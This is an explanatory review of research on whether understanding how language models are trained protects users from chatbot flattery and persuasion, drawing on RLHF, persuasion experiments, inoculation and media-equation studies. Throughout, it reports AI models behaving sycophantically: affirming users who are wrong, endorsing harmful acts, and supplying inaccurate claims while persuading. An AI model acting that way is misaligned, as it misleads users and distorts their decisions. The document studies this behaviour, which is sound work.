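# Does knowing how language models work protect people from their persuasion?

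## What it means to know how a language model works, and to be persuaded by one

A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then tune it to answer people, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these tuned models. Talking to a chatbot can change what a person believes or does. Models also tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user whether or not the user is right.

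People are often told that knowing how a language model works will make them harder to flatter or persuade. There are reasons to expect that, but also reasons to expect two other outcomes. Knowledge might lower people's opinion of the model without changing its effect on them. Or it might help but leave some risk, even for a user who knew everything about the system. Testing these possibilities requires specifying what the user knows and what counts as persuasion, because each can mean several things that don't always occur together.

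### How training can produce flattery

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. In the first, the model learns to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text. It can then continue almost any passage, but it may well follow a question with another question instead of answering it. Next, the developer collects example answers, from people or from existing models, and adjusts the model to imitate them. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this sequence for ChatGPT. The company scores answers for correctness, helpfulness and safety, and also for whether users like them.

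Much of the scoring is based on the choices of people who compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The developer uses these choices to build a reward model, a second program that gives every answer a number, r. In the usual version, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so people split evenly when the scores are equal, and about 73% prefer A when it scores one point higher. If people tend to prefer answers that side with the user, the reward model gives answers points for agreeing.

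Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the effect of reinforcement learning on how often a model agrees with mistaken users. In the idealised case, it multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly the developer pushes the model towards high scores. Agreement with a mistaken user therefore grows exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. In an invented example, a model sides with mistaken users 20% of the time before reinforcement learning, agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections, and β is 1. Training then raises the odds of agreement from 1:4 to about 2.7:4, which doubles the rate to about 40%.

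Real reward models do favor agreement with the user on some questions. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When they picked the top-scoring reply from increasingly large pools, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest, so selecting for high reward can also make a model more truthful.

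Earlier research had pointed to human preferences as a possible cause of this. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. They also found in existing preference data that people were more likely to choose a response if it matched the user's views. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of its GPT-4o model. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, and the company began withdrawing it three days after release. OpenAI thought the clicks had probably amplified the shift, together with other changes in the update.

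Newer work from Meta suggests that raters liking flattery only partly explains why models flatter, so a user who has learned only that explanation has learned something partly wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded responses from three large preference datasets and measured how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one. The margins were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they were often largest where the user was right. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two answers, the margin reached 23.4 points for moral and interpersonal claims that were invalid, while in a dataset that sampled annotators across five countries it was slightly negative. Factors outside the preference data also contributed. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised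 inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

### What a user might know

Suppose a woman has written a business plan for a café that also repairs bicycles. She pastes it into a chatbot, says she is sure it will work, and gets a warm reply that praises the plan as distinctive and well thought out.

She may know only that a program wrote the reply, which is knowledge of source. She can then rule out the flattering thought that somebody with experience of cafés has read the plan and liked it, but she can't tell whether the praise is too high, too low or about right.

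She may also know that chatbots tend to praise what users show them, or that a company can instruct its chatbot to push a product, such as a loan. She then knows which way to adjust her judgment of a reply. *Ask don't tell*, by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, found that models were substantially more sycophantic when the user made a statement than when the user asked a question, and that sycophancy increased with the certainty the user expressed. So she could start a new conversation, leave out how sure she is, and ask what would make such a café fail. She still can't tell how much to discount the reply she already has, since a good plan would have drawn praise too.

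Knowing how a language model works means knowing the stages described above and why they lead to the outputs they do. Unlike a bare warning, this knowledge is something she can apply to cases nobody warned her about. She might suspect that a profile saved from earlier chats is making the replies more agreeable, or notice that a confident figure for the local cycling market could come from a process that produces likely text without checking it. But she can't use this knowledge to work out how many people on her street own bicycles. An experienced café owner who had never heard of reinforcement learning would probably judge the plan better than she could.

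An engineer who trains language models knows how they work, but has also spent years watching them fail, has a technical education, earns more than most people and quite possibly likes the technology. If engineers turn out to be harder to flatter, any of these could be the reason. Surveys make the effect of knowing how models work even harder to isolate, because they measure "AI literacy", a general competence in understanding, using and judging AI, usually by asking people to rate themselves.

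### What it would mean to be persuaded

The woman with the café plan could think less of the chatbot after talking to it, yet believe more firmly in her plan and sign a lease. Her opinion of the chatbot, her change of belief, and her action are separate outcomes, so a study that measures one of them may miss the others.

Trust is an especially poor guide to whether a model has misled someone. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The models moved average belief substantially in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI than people who heard the case against it.

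A chatbot's effect on what people believe can also differ from its effect on what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models urged 14,779 British adults to support and sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. But how much a version of the chatbot increased support for a petition barely predicted how many signatures it produced. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, though with so few conditions the experiments could have missed a moderate link. Instructing the model to give many facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. A lesson that taught people to doubt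 a chatbot's facts might therefore weaken its effect on their opinions but do little to change what they sign.

### Measuring protection

A persuasion effect is the difference between people who had the persuasive conversation and similar people who did not. Protection compares that effect in two groups:

protection = 1 − (effect among informed people ÷ effect among uninformed people)

If a chatbot moves uninformed people 10 points on a 100-point scale and informed people 6 points, protection is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. Zero means the knowledge made no difference, 100% means the chatbot had no effect on informed people, and a negative figure means it moved them further than it moved uninformed people. The formula counts all resistance as protection, including resistance to good arguments, so it can't show whether people have become better at judging arguments.

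Each effect needs its own comparison group, so there are four groups, and errors in both effects add to the error in the ratio. If the effects of 10 and 6 points each have a margin of error of 2 points, the 40% reduction could be anywhere from about 17% to 63%. It will be hard to tell weak protection from strong protection with a small experiment.

The comparison has a worse problem if people sort themselves into the groups. If the 6 points came from software engineers and the 10 from everybody else, the formula would still give 40%, but perhaps the engineers had firmer opinions to begin with or had heard the arguments before. The bias can also run the other way. People who use chatbots all day may know a lot about them and also like them, and the liking could hide a real benefit of the knowledge. Researchers can avoid these biases by assigning the knowledge at random. Half the participants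 get a lesson on how developers train models, and half get an equally long lesson on something else. Within each half, chance also decides who has the persuasive conversation and who has a neutral one. Apart from luck, the informed and uninformed groups then differ only in the lesson they got, so the lesson explains any difference between the two effects. Comparisons of people who happen to know more or less can suggest that knowledge protects them, but can't show that the knowledge caused the difference.

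### How far models move people

Language models can change people's views enough for protection to matter. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on the size of the effect. It reports three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The average condition moved people 9.4 points. In a follow-up a month later, between 36 and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

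Model size and personal data mattered less than many had feared. Training with ten times more computing power was associated with about 1.6 extra points of persuasion, and giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point. Later-stage training mattered more. Two releases of GPT-4o that differed only in that training were 3.5 points apart. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from about 6 points to 9, level with one of those GPT-4o releases, when a reward model picked the replies it predicted would be most persuasive.

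Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight instructions, and the most effective was to supply facts and evidence. It shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive, and people's views shifted more when a conversation contained more checkable claims. But the instruction also reduced accuracy. Overall, 81% of claims were rated accurate, but for the March 2025 release of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% under this one. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, though. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Knowing that chatbots make things up may therefore not protect users from being persuaded by them.

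Studies with newer models confirm the size of the effect but complicate the link with accuracy. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the 2025 average, and 95.7% of them were judged accurate. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than campaign advertisements. The information instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 percentage points to 11.

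*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on political attitudes that compared AI models with human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The models ranged from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the experiments with debaters, the models moved people's attitudes about 14 points and the debaters about 8. When the researchers limited the models to human typing speed and message length, the models no longer outperformed debaters who had since been coached, which again suggests that the models' advantage came from the volume of claims they made. Whether listeners thought a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. Among people who came back five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points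 to 1.9.

All of these studies paid people to sit through an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For some, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The main reason seems to be lack of opportunity, since 40% of the people with the persuasive version never encountered a mention of basic income. When the effect is that small, knowing how language models work can do very little to reduce it. Flattery doesn't lack opportunities in the same way, because users bring up the subject themselves, as the woman with the café plan did.

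## The case that knowledge protects: forewarning, persuasion knowledge and inoculation

Psychologists studied how to help people resist persuasion decades before language models existed. They warned people that a persuasive message was coming, taught them the tricks persuaders use, or gave them weak arguments to practise refuting. Each method had some success, and this research is the best reason to expect that users who understand language models will be harder to persuade. The strongest form of the argument is that persuasion works partly because people don't notice it. Someone who knows why a chatbot praises and argues as it does would notice, and would then discount the praise or look for what the chatbot left out.

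### Recognising a tactic

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) gives a general account of how knowledge could protect people from persuasion, developed for consumers facing advertisers and salespeople. In the model, a person facing a persuasion attempt can draw on knowledge of the topic, of the persuader, and of persuasion itself, which includes what persuaders want, what tactics they use and how to cope with them. The model has become more influential over the past 30 years, according to *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025).

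Friestad and Wright's idea of the "change of meaning" matters most for chatbots. Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that the coat he is trying on suits him. He takes this as her honest opinion, and so as evidence about the coat, until he realises that she says it to everyone. He then treats the same words as evidence that she wants to sell coats. He may still buy the coat, because coping with a tactic doesn't require rejecting the offer, but he will have to judge it some other way.

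The woman with the café plan could go through the same change. At first she takes "distinctive and well thought out" as an assessment. Once she knows that training can reward a model for agreeing with its user, she sees it as praise the model might well have given a poor plan too. She can see this without knowing anything about cafés.

People who have this knowledge may not use it, though. Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that whether people inferred that somebody was trying to persuade them depended on how easily the idea came to mind and how much mental capacity they had to spare, according to *Persuasion and attitude change*, an online digest of consumer research.

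### Warning people in advance

Forewarning is the simplest kind of protection to test, since the experimenter only has to tell some people what is coming. Petty and Cacioppo (1979), in *Effects of Forewarning of Persuasive Intent and Involvement on Cognitive Responses*, warned some undergraduates but not others that a message was meant to persuade them. The warning made students less persuaded, and they thought of more counterarguments and had fewer favorable thoughts. These effects were stronger when the topic was directly relevant to the students than when it was only indirectly relevant.

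Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, put the results of this experiment and dozens of others on a common scale, d, the difference between two groups' average attitudes divided by the standard deviation. The 1979 warning reduced persuasion by 1.32 standard deviations among students whom the topic affected directly. That is a very large effect, but the comparison included only 41 students. Among the other students, the reduction was 0.17 standard deviations.

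In two experiments from 1977, Petty and Cacioppo found that a persuasive message could even backfire on students who had been warned about it. They told students the topic and position of a coming message and had them write down their thoughts while they waited. After the message, these students were about 0.75 standard deviations further from its position than students who had received neither warning nor message.

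Most warnings do less than that. Across 17 studies that measured attitudes after the message, Wood and Quinn found that warned people were 0.38 standard deviations less persuaded than unwarned people, so the average warned person was less persuaded than about 65% of the unwarned. But in seven comparisons, warned people who heard the message still ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to its position than people who had heard nothing.

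These averages give a rough estimate of protection. If warned people moved 0.21 and unwarned people moved 0.38 more, or 0.59, then protection is 1 − 0.21/0.59, about 64%. But the two averages come from different sets of studies, and single studies that made both comparisons give different results. The same calculation gives about 39% for a 1986 experiment by Fukada and 34% for a 1975 experiment by Hass and Grady. In a 1974 study by Hollander, warned students moved nearly twice as far as unwarned ones. The topic was joining the Peace Corps, which had little relevance for these first-year students.

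In six experiments that varied whether the topic mattered to the audience, warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when it mattered and by 0.01 when it didn't. Having time to think between the warning and the message also made a difference. In three studies, the experimenters kept people busy with another task during that time, and the warnings had no detectable effect.

Wood and Quinn concluded that a warning works by prompting people to think of reasons for the view they already hold. Warnings that announced an intention to persuade reduced persuasion by 0.45 standard deviations, and warnings that gave only the topic and position reduced it by 0.42. The difference should be larger under a rival explanation, reactance, in which people reject a message because they resent an attempt to limit their freedom of opinion.

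Warnings can also temporarily move people *towards* the position they are about to hear. In 20 studies that measured attitudes after the warning but before the message, the shift was 0.37 standard deviations. It was 0.71 when the warning described the speaker as an expert, about zero when it described a peer, and 0.88 when people learned that earlier audiences had found the message persuasive. Wood and Quinn's explanation is that people who expect to lose an argument can avoid feeling gullible by agreeing beforehand. The shift almost disappeared when the experimenters cancelled the message. On topics that mattered to people, warnings moved them away from the position instead.

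A notice telling users that chatbots are expert persuaders that have changed thousands of minds would have the same features, so it could make some people give in before the chatbot makes its case. The damage would probably be brief. In a 1965 experiment by McGuire and Millman, warned people moved 0.24 standard deviations towards the message before they read it, but after reading it they were no different from people who hadn't been warned, so the warning hadn't protected them either.

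### Inoculation

A warning leaves people to find their own counterarguments. In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people would resist persuasion better if they had already met a weak version of the argument against their belief, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. His early experiments used beliefs that nearly everyone held and nobody had needed to defend, such as the idea that people should brush their teeth after every meal.

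Someone who believes in brushing their teeth often first learns that this belief is open to attack. McGuire called this the threat, and it is meant to give people a reason to prepare. They then read a weakened attack, perhaps a brief claim that frequent brushing wears away the enamel, followed by a refutation. They may also write a refutation of their own. When they later meet the attack at full strength, they have an answer ready and some experience of answering. The alternative, a supportive defence, would only give them more reasons to brush their teeth.

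A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains combined 54 tests of inoculation and found that inoculated people resisted later attacks better than people who had received a supportive defence or no treatment. Inoculation worked equally well whether the later attack used the arguments people had seen refuted or new ones, so people had learned more than specific rebuttals. McGuire's theory predicts that treatments that produce more threat will produce more resistance, but the meta-analysis found no significant increase. Protection weakened after about two weeks.

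Some of the protection from inoculation can carry over to other subjects. In *Examining the "Blanket of Protection" Conferred by Inoculation* (2016), inoculated participants changed their attitudes less than a control group on two of three topics that the treatment had not covered. Counterarguing seemed to be the main reason. In *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* (Lewandowsky and Yesilada, 2021), inoculation videos made people more resistant to both kinds of disinformation.

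Newer programmes aim for this breadth from the start. *Technique-Based Inoculation Against Real-World Misinformation* (2022) distinguishes inoculation against a particular claim from inoculation against a technique that many misleading messages share. Refuting a false claim about a vaccine helps with that claim, while learning to spot a false dichotomy, which presents two options as the only ones, could help with messages about vaccines, schools or crime. Only the second approach is practical for chatbots, because nobody can refute in advance everything a model might generate.

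In the online game *Bad News*, players learn manipulation techniques by using them to produce misinformation. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and others have also taught such techniques through videos, which require less effort than the game and can reach far more people.

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five 90-second videos. Each warned viewers about a manipulation technique, explained what was wrong with it and showed a harmless example, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*. In six experiments, 6,464 Americans watched either one of these videos or a video about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts. Some posts used the technique, while others made a similar point without it.

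The main measure was discernment, here the difference between a person's ratings of the manipulative posts and of the neutral ones. Across the first five experiments, which each tested a different video, people's ability to recognize which posts used the technique improved by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. Discernment improved less than half as much for how trustworthy the posts seemed (about 0.21) and for willingness to share them (about 0.17). The experiments didn't require anyone to resist a persuasive argument, so they can't show how much the videos would reduce persuasion.

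The same researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. About 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, the researchers showed a random 30% of them one headline, such as a claim that we must either improve education or deal with street crime, and asked which technique it used. They compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who hadn't seen the videos. Viewers were about 5% better at recognising the technique. On a scale for comparing proportions, the effect was 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest effect of interest.

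That small gain may overstate the advertisement's benefit. Users could skip the advertisement, so those who kept watching may already have been more attentive than the comparison group. Every test headline also used a manipulation technique, so the test couldn't have shown whether viewers had started to see manipulation everywhere. Still, each view cost about five cents, so even a small benefit could be worthwhile across millions of people.

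How long the benefit lasts depends on the format and on reminders. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) reports five experiments that followed a total of 11,759 people. Inoculation by text or video could remain effective for a month, while the effects of games seemed to fade faster. Boosters that strengthened people's memory of the lesson also strengthened their fading resistance. Lewandowsky and Yesilada describe an earlier study in which the benefit of a 15-minute misinformation game wore off within two months, but lasted three months when researchers tested players repeatedly during that time.

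### From human persuaders to chatbots

None of these experiments involved a language model. For their results to mean that understanding models protects users, four things have to be true:

1. Models influence people through tactics that people can learn to recognise.
2. Knowing how a model works helps people recognise those tactics.
3. People apply that knowledge during a conversation.
4. Applying it weakens the model's effect on them.

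A lesson could work well at every step and still do little overall, because weaknesses at each step multiply. As an invented example, suppose recognisable tactics account for half of a chatbot's effect, a lesson lets people recognise them 80% of the time when they look, people remember to look half the time, and recognising a tactic removes two thirds of its effect. The lesson would then remove 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.67, or about 13%, of the chatbot's effect.

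The older research best supports the idea that applying knowledge weakens persuasion. But nearly all the forewarning experiments used messages that opposed what people already believed, whereas a sycophantic chatbot agrees with them. If warnings work by making people think of reasons for their existing view, a warning about flattery could lead the café owner to think of more reasons why her plan is good. Wood and Quinn found only four studies that warned people about a message that took their side of the issue but was more extreme. The warnings had no significant effect on attitudes, which these studies measured before the message arrived.

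The change of meaning that Friestad and Wright describe might work better against flattery, because it would lead her to discount the praise without arguing against her own opinion. However, the warning experiments don't test this effect.

It is less clear whether people would apply their knowledge in conversation. Users often ask chatbots about things that matter to them, and that is when warnings have worked best. But someone deciding whether to sign a lease is thinking about rent and customers, which may leave little attention for how the chatbot is talking. Wood and Quinn included only experiments in which the message came within 15 minutes of the warning, while a chatbot user may have taken a course on AI last year. People in the inoculation experiments were also asked directly whether a post used a technique, but a chatbot user has to think of the question herself.

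Some of the tactics language models use, such as lavish praise, are easy to spot. Political persuasion is harder to spot. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which has little in common with scapegoating or emotional manipulation. A false statistic can look exactly like a true one. People could learn to be wary of any reply packed with claims, but they would then discount accurate replies as well.

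The largest gap is that inoculation teaches people about persuasive attacks, whereas a lesson in how language models are trained teaches them about a source. A video about false dichotomies shows viewers the trick, an example and how to answer it. After a lecture on reward models, people still have to work out that a chatbot's praise may be inflated, and what to do about it. Neither the forewarning nor the inoculation research tested whether people can work this out from what they know about the source. Finding out requires experiments with real chatbots, and researchers have since tried both warnings about a model's aims and a tutorial on how models are trained.

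### Inoculation as a basis for AI literacy

Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, gives the most detailed argument for extending inoculation theory to chatbots. He argues that people need to experience a model's failures under guidance, because being told about them won't be enough. He expects learners to begin with enthusiasm, become disillusioned when a model fails, and end up able to judge when to accept an answer, when to check it and when to ask a human expert.

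Komissarov also says his plan differs from ordinary inoculation. A chatbot's flattery usually comes from training for approval rather than a plan to manipulate the user. Inoculation normally protects an attitude people already hold, whereas he wants to build a new skill. He suspects that 90-second videos would be too short, and that learners may need to rely on a model's work and suffer the consequences.

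His evidence comes from an online programming course with 57 students, which he and a voice agent running on Claude taught together in autumn 2025. One student asked the model about the statistical methods in a project, and it praised them extensively, but a classmate immediately spotted a fundamental error in the design. The student then began routinely asking what was wrong with an approach before asking whether it was good. Another student let the model design a whole application and found it "humiliating" when the result failed publicly. He went back to designing the structure himself and used the model for individual functions.

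These stories fit the theory but don't test it. The course had no control group and no validated measure of trust before and after, and Komissarov made the observations himself, knowing what he hoped to see. He calls the use of inoculation for AI "empirically untested" and presents his paper as a proposal.

Some of the older findings also count against his claim that instruction can't replace experience. He treats telling students that models make things up as a supportive defence, which gives reasons for a belief and did worse than inoculation. But telling students this warns them of a danger, so it is closer to forewarning, which often works by itself. He also relies on the shock of failure to supply the threat, yet Banas and Rains found that more threat did not significantly increase resistance. In the experiments that tracked inoculation over time, the effects of reading or watching seemed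 to last longer than those of playing a game.

Komissarov gives knowledge of how AI works only a modest role in his framework. He lists eight things that learners should acquire and rates how directly each would counter various harms. He expects an intuitive understanding of how AI works to help most against treating a model as an authority or becoming attached to it. He rates its link to countering false beliefs as only plausible, and he does not claim that it would counter distorted value judgments or the handing over of decisions to a model. He calls even the link to authority and attachment speculative, because he knows of no evidence that understanding the mechanism makes people less likely to see a model as human.

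Komissarov proposes a randomised trial comparing inoculation-based teaching, factual instruction alone and no teaching, with a later check on how people actually use AI. If the factual instruction covered little besides how models work, comparing it with no teaching could test whether that knowledge has any effect by itself. But he would measure how well people calibrate their trust, so the trial would also need a persuasion test to show whether they had become harder to persuade.

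## The case that knowledge changes what people think of the machine but not its effect on them

Praise may affect even people who see through it. If so, the case for forewarning is weaker for praise, because it depends on people being less affected by tactics they see through. A person can know that a compliment is automatic, think less of whoever gave it, and still feel more pleased with herself. The woman with the café plan might read "distinctive and well thought out", remind herself that chatbots write this to everybody, and feel surer of her plan anyway.

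On this view, people's opinion of the machine falls as they learn about it, while its influence on them stays about the same.

### Treating computers as people

The idea goes back to the 1990s, when psychologists repeated experiments on how people behave towards each other, but with a computer in place of one of the people. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, counted 35 studies that had replaced real people and places with media.

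In *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*, Miura and Nittono describe a 1994 experiment in which a computer taught people trivia, tested them on it and then praised its own performance. People rated the computer as friendlier and more competent when they entered their ratings on it than when they used a second computer or paper, much as they might be polite to someone's face. Fogg and Nass (1997) found in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different one.

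These people probably didn't think a computer had feelings. Johnson and Gardner (2007), in *The Media Equation and team formation*, point out that most participants in this research were experienced computer users with a university-level education. Afterwards they insisted that they would never respond socially to a computer, and denied that they had just done so. Johnson and Gardner favor an explanation called mindlessness. Computers use words, respond to what people type and fill roles that people used to fill, and these cues trigger habits learned from dealing with other people. The habits don't depend on what someone believes about computers, so correcting the belief may not change the habits.

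But it does seem to matter somewhat whether people believe they are talking to a machine. Johnson and Gardner review experiments in which some people thought they were typing to a person and others to a computer. Most found the same kind of social response in both groups, but a stronger one towards the supposed person. In Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation*, for example, people who believed their partner was human put more effort into the relationship. In another experiment, people found the partner equally funny and likeable either way, but showed more amusement and made more sociable comments when they thought it was human. Their belief about the partner changed their behavior but not their opinion of it, which is the reverse of what this position predicts.

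### Praise that people know to be random

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, ran the classic test of whether flattery from a computer works on people who know it is empty. Participants played a game in which they thought of an animal and the computer asked yes-or-no questions, then guessed. When it guessed wrong, the participant typed in a new question to help it do better. One group got generic feedback, a second got praise they believed was sincere, and a third got praise they knew had nothing to do with what they had written. Nass and Yen, in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, describe what appears to be the same experiment, and add that the researchers told the third group the computer had no way of evaluating them.

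People who got the empty praise were in a better mood than those who got generic feedback, thought they had performed better, and thought more highly of both the interaction and the computer. They responded much like the people who believed the praise was sincere.

This is close to a direct measure of protection, because the two praised groups differed in what they knew about the praise. The estimate is near zero, but it is very rough. With 41 participants, each group had about 14 people, and a difference between groups of that size usually has to reach about 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Knowledge could have weakened the flattery's effect considerably without the experiment detecting it. The result also fits only the half of the position that says knowledge doesn't change the machine's effect. According to Nass and Yen, people thought the flattering computer was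 as smart as the accurate one, so their knowledge hadn't lowered their opinion of the machine.

A later attempt to repeat the experiment had weaker results. Miura and Nittono told 60 Japanese students that the computer's feedback was random, then gave them mostly praise, mostly criticism or no comments. They excluded ten students from the analysis for extreme answers. Praise made students calmer, at 8.6 on a scale from 3 to 12, compared with 7.3 for those who got no comments. But it didn't make them like the computer more or significantly raise their ratings of their own performance. Criticism lowered students' liking for the computer from 4.6 to 3.7 on a 7-point scale, even though they had been told the comments were random. The comments didn't change how readily people did what the computer asked, either in this experiment or in a companion quiz with 72 students.

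Experience with computers doesn't reliably protect people either. In 2004, Johnson, Gardner and Wiles used Fogg and Nass's task and found that flattery from a computer improved experienced users' mood and their view of the computer's performance. It didn't have these effects on inexperienced users. This contradicts what most people in an informal survey expected, which was that experienced users would be the least likely to treat a computer as a person. Johnson and Gardner suggest that practice lets people use computers with less conscious thought, which makes them more likely to follow social habits.

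In Johnson and Gardner's own 2007 experiment with 60 students, however, experienced users who had a computer on their team rated its information lower and made their own answers less like its answers. Johnson and Gardner count this as a social response too, since people can be especially harsh towards a member of their own group. If the theory can explain experienced users being swayed both more and less, it doesn't help much in predicting what knowledge will do. Experience also may not measure knowledge, since someone can use a computer for 20 years without learning how it works.

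### Two attitudes towards a flatterer

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta offered an explanation of how flattery could still work on people who saw through it. In experiments summarised by their university, HKUST (2010), people read a leaflet in which a department store complimented them on their fashion sense, though the store had never seen them and obviously wanted their money. Some people had five seconds to answer each question, while others could take as long as they liked. Those who had to hurry were far more positive about both the leaflet and the store.

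Chan and Sengupta concluded that people form two attitudes toward a store that compliments them. The automatic one comes from the pleasure of the compliment, and people may not be aware of it. The considered one is less favorable and comes from thinking about why the store complimented them. It doesn't replace the automatic attitude, which remains when people aren't thinking about the store's motive.

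In another experiment, people chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store that hadn't flattered anybody. The flattering store's coupon was chosen by 54% of those who decided right after reading and 80% of those who decided three days later. Chan and Sengupta argue that by then people found it harder to recall their reasons for doubting the store, and the good feeling had more influence.

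In a third experiment, people who wrote about one of their own good qualities before seeing the leaflet were less swayed by it, forming a less favorable automatic attitude to the store than people who hadn't. This suggests that flattery works by satisfying people's wish to think well of themselves, and that learning about the flatterer's motives doesn't weaken that wish.

These experiments offer the best psychological mechanism for this position, but the evidence is limited. HKUST's *The Business of Emotion* reports that one of the studies had 55 students. Everyone who read the leaflet could see through it, so there was no uninformed group to compare them with to measure protection. Seeing through it also did help people who had time to think. The experiments measured attitudes to the store, and the equivalent for the café owner would be going back to the same chatbot next week, not overrating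 her plan. Still, the coupon result is a reason to be cautious about lessons that researchers test straight away, when people's doubts are freshest.

### Advice with a human or AI label

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test with language models, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models told users that they had acted well. The models, which they tested between March and August 2025, ranged from GPT-5 to small open models from Meta and Mistral.

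The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, apparently meaning percentage points. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The researchers also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only those where the community had decided they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these. When given statements describing harmful acts, such as deceiving an employer, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

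Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum, such as a dispute over household responsibilities, and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote both kinds of reply, basing the critical ones on arguments that people on Reddit had made. In the last experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot designed to be either sycophantic or critical. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behavior.

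The table gives the difference between people who got supportive replies and people who got critical ones, in points on a 7-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Varied besides sycophancy | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2a, imagined dilemma | 804 | Warm or machine-like style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Study 2b, imagined dilemma | 801 | Human or AI label | +1.53 | −1.03 |
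| Study 3, real conflict | 800 | Nothing | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These are large effects for a single reply or a short chat. About 75% of people who got critical replies apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those who got supportive replies. But the study had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The figures therefore combine the effects of flattery and criticism, and some of the gap may come from critical replies making people feel worse about what they did.

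Study 2b separates people's opinion of the machine from its effect on them. The researchers told half the participants that the reply came from another person and half that it came from an AI. A model had written every reply, and the wording was the same for both groups.

The AI label lowered people's opinion of the adviser. They rated its moral trustworthiness about 1.1 points lower and its competence about 0.6 points lower, on scales from 0 to 7, than people who thought the reply came from a human. They also rated the reply's quality lower and were less willing to ask the same source again. But the label made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it didn't significantly change the effect of sycophancy on either. Cheng and colleagues concluded that people's skepticism of the AI did not protect them from its influence. They note that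 other experiments with AI labels have also not found that labels reduce persuasion.

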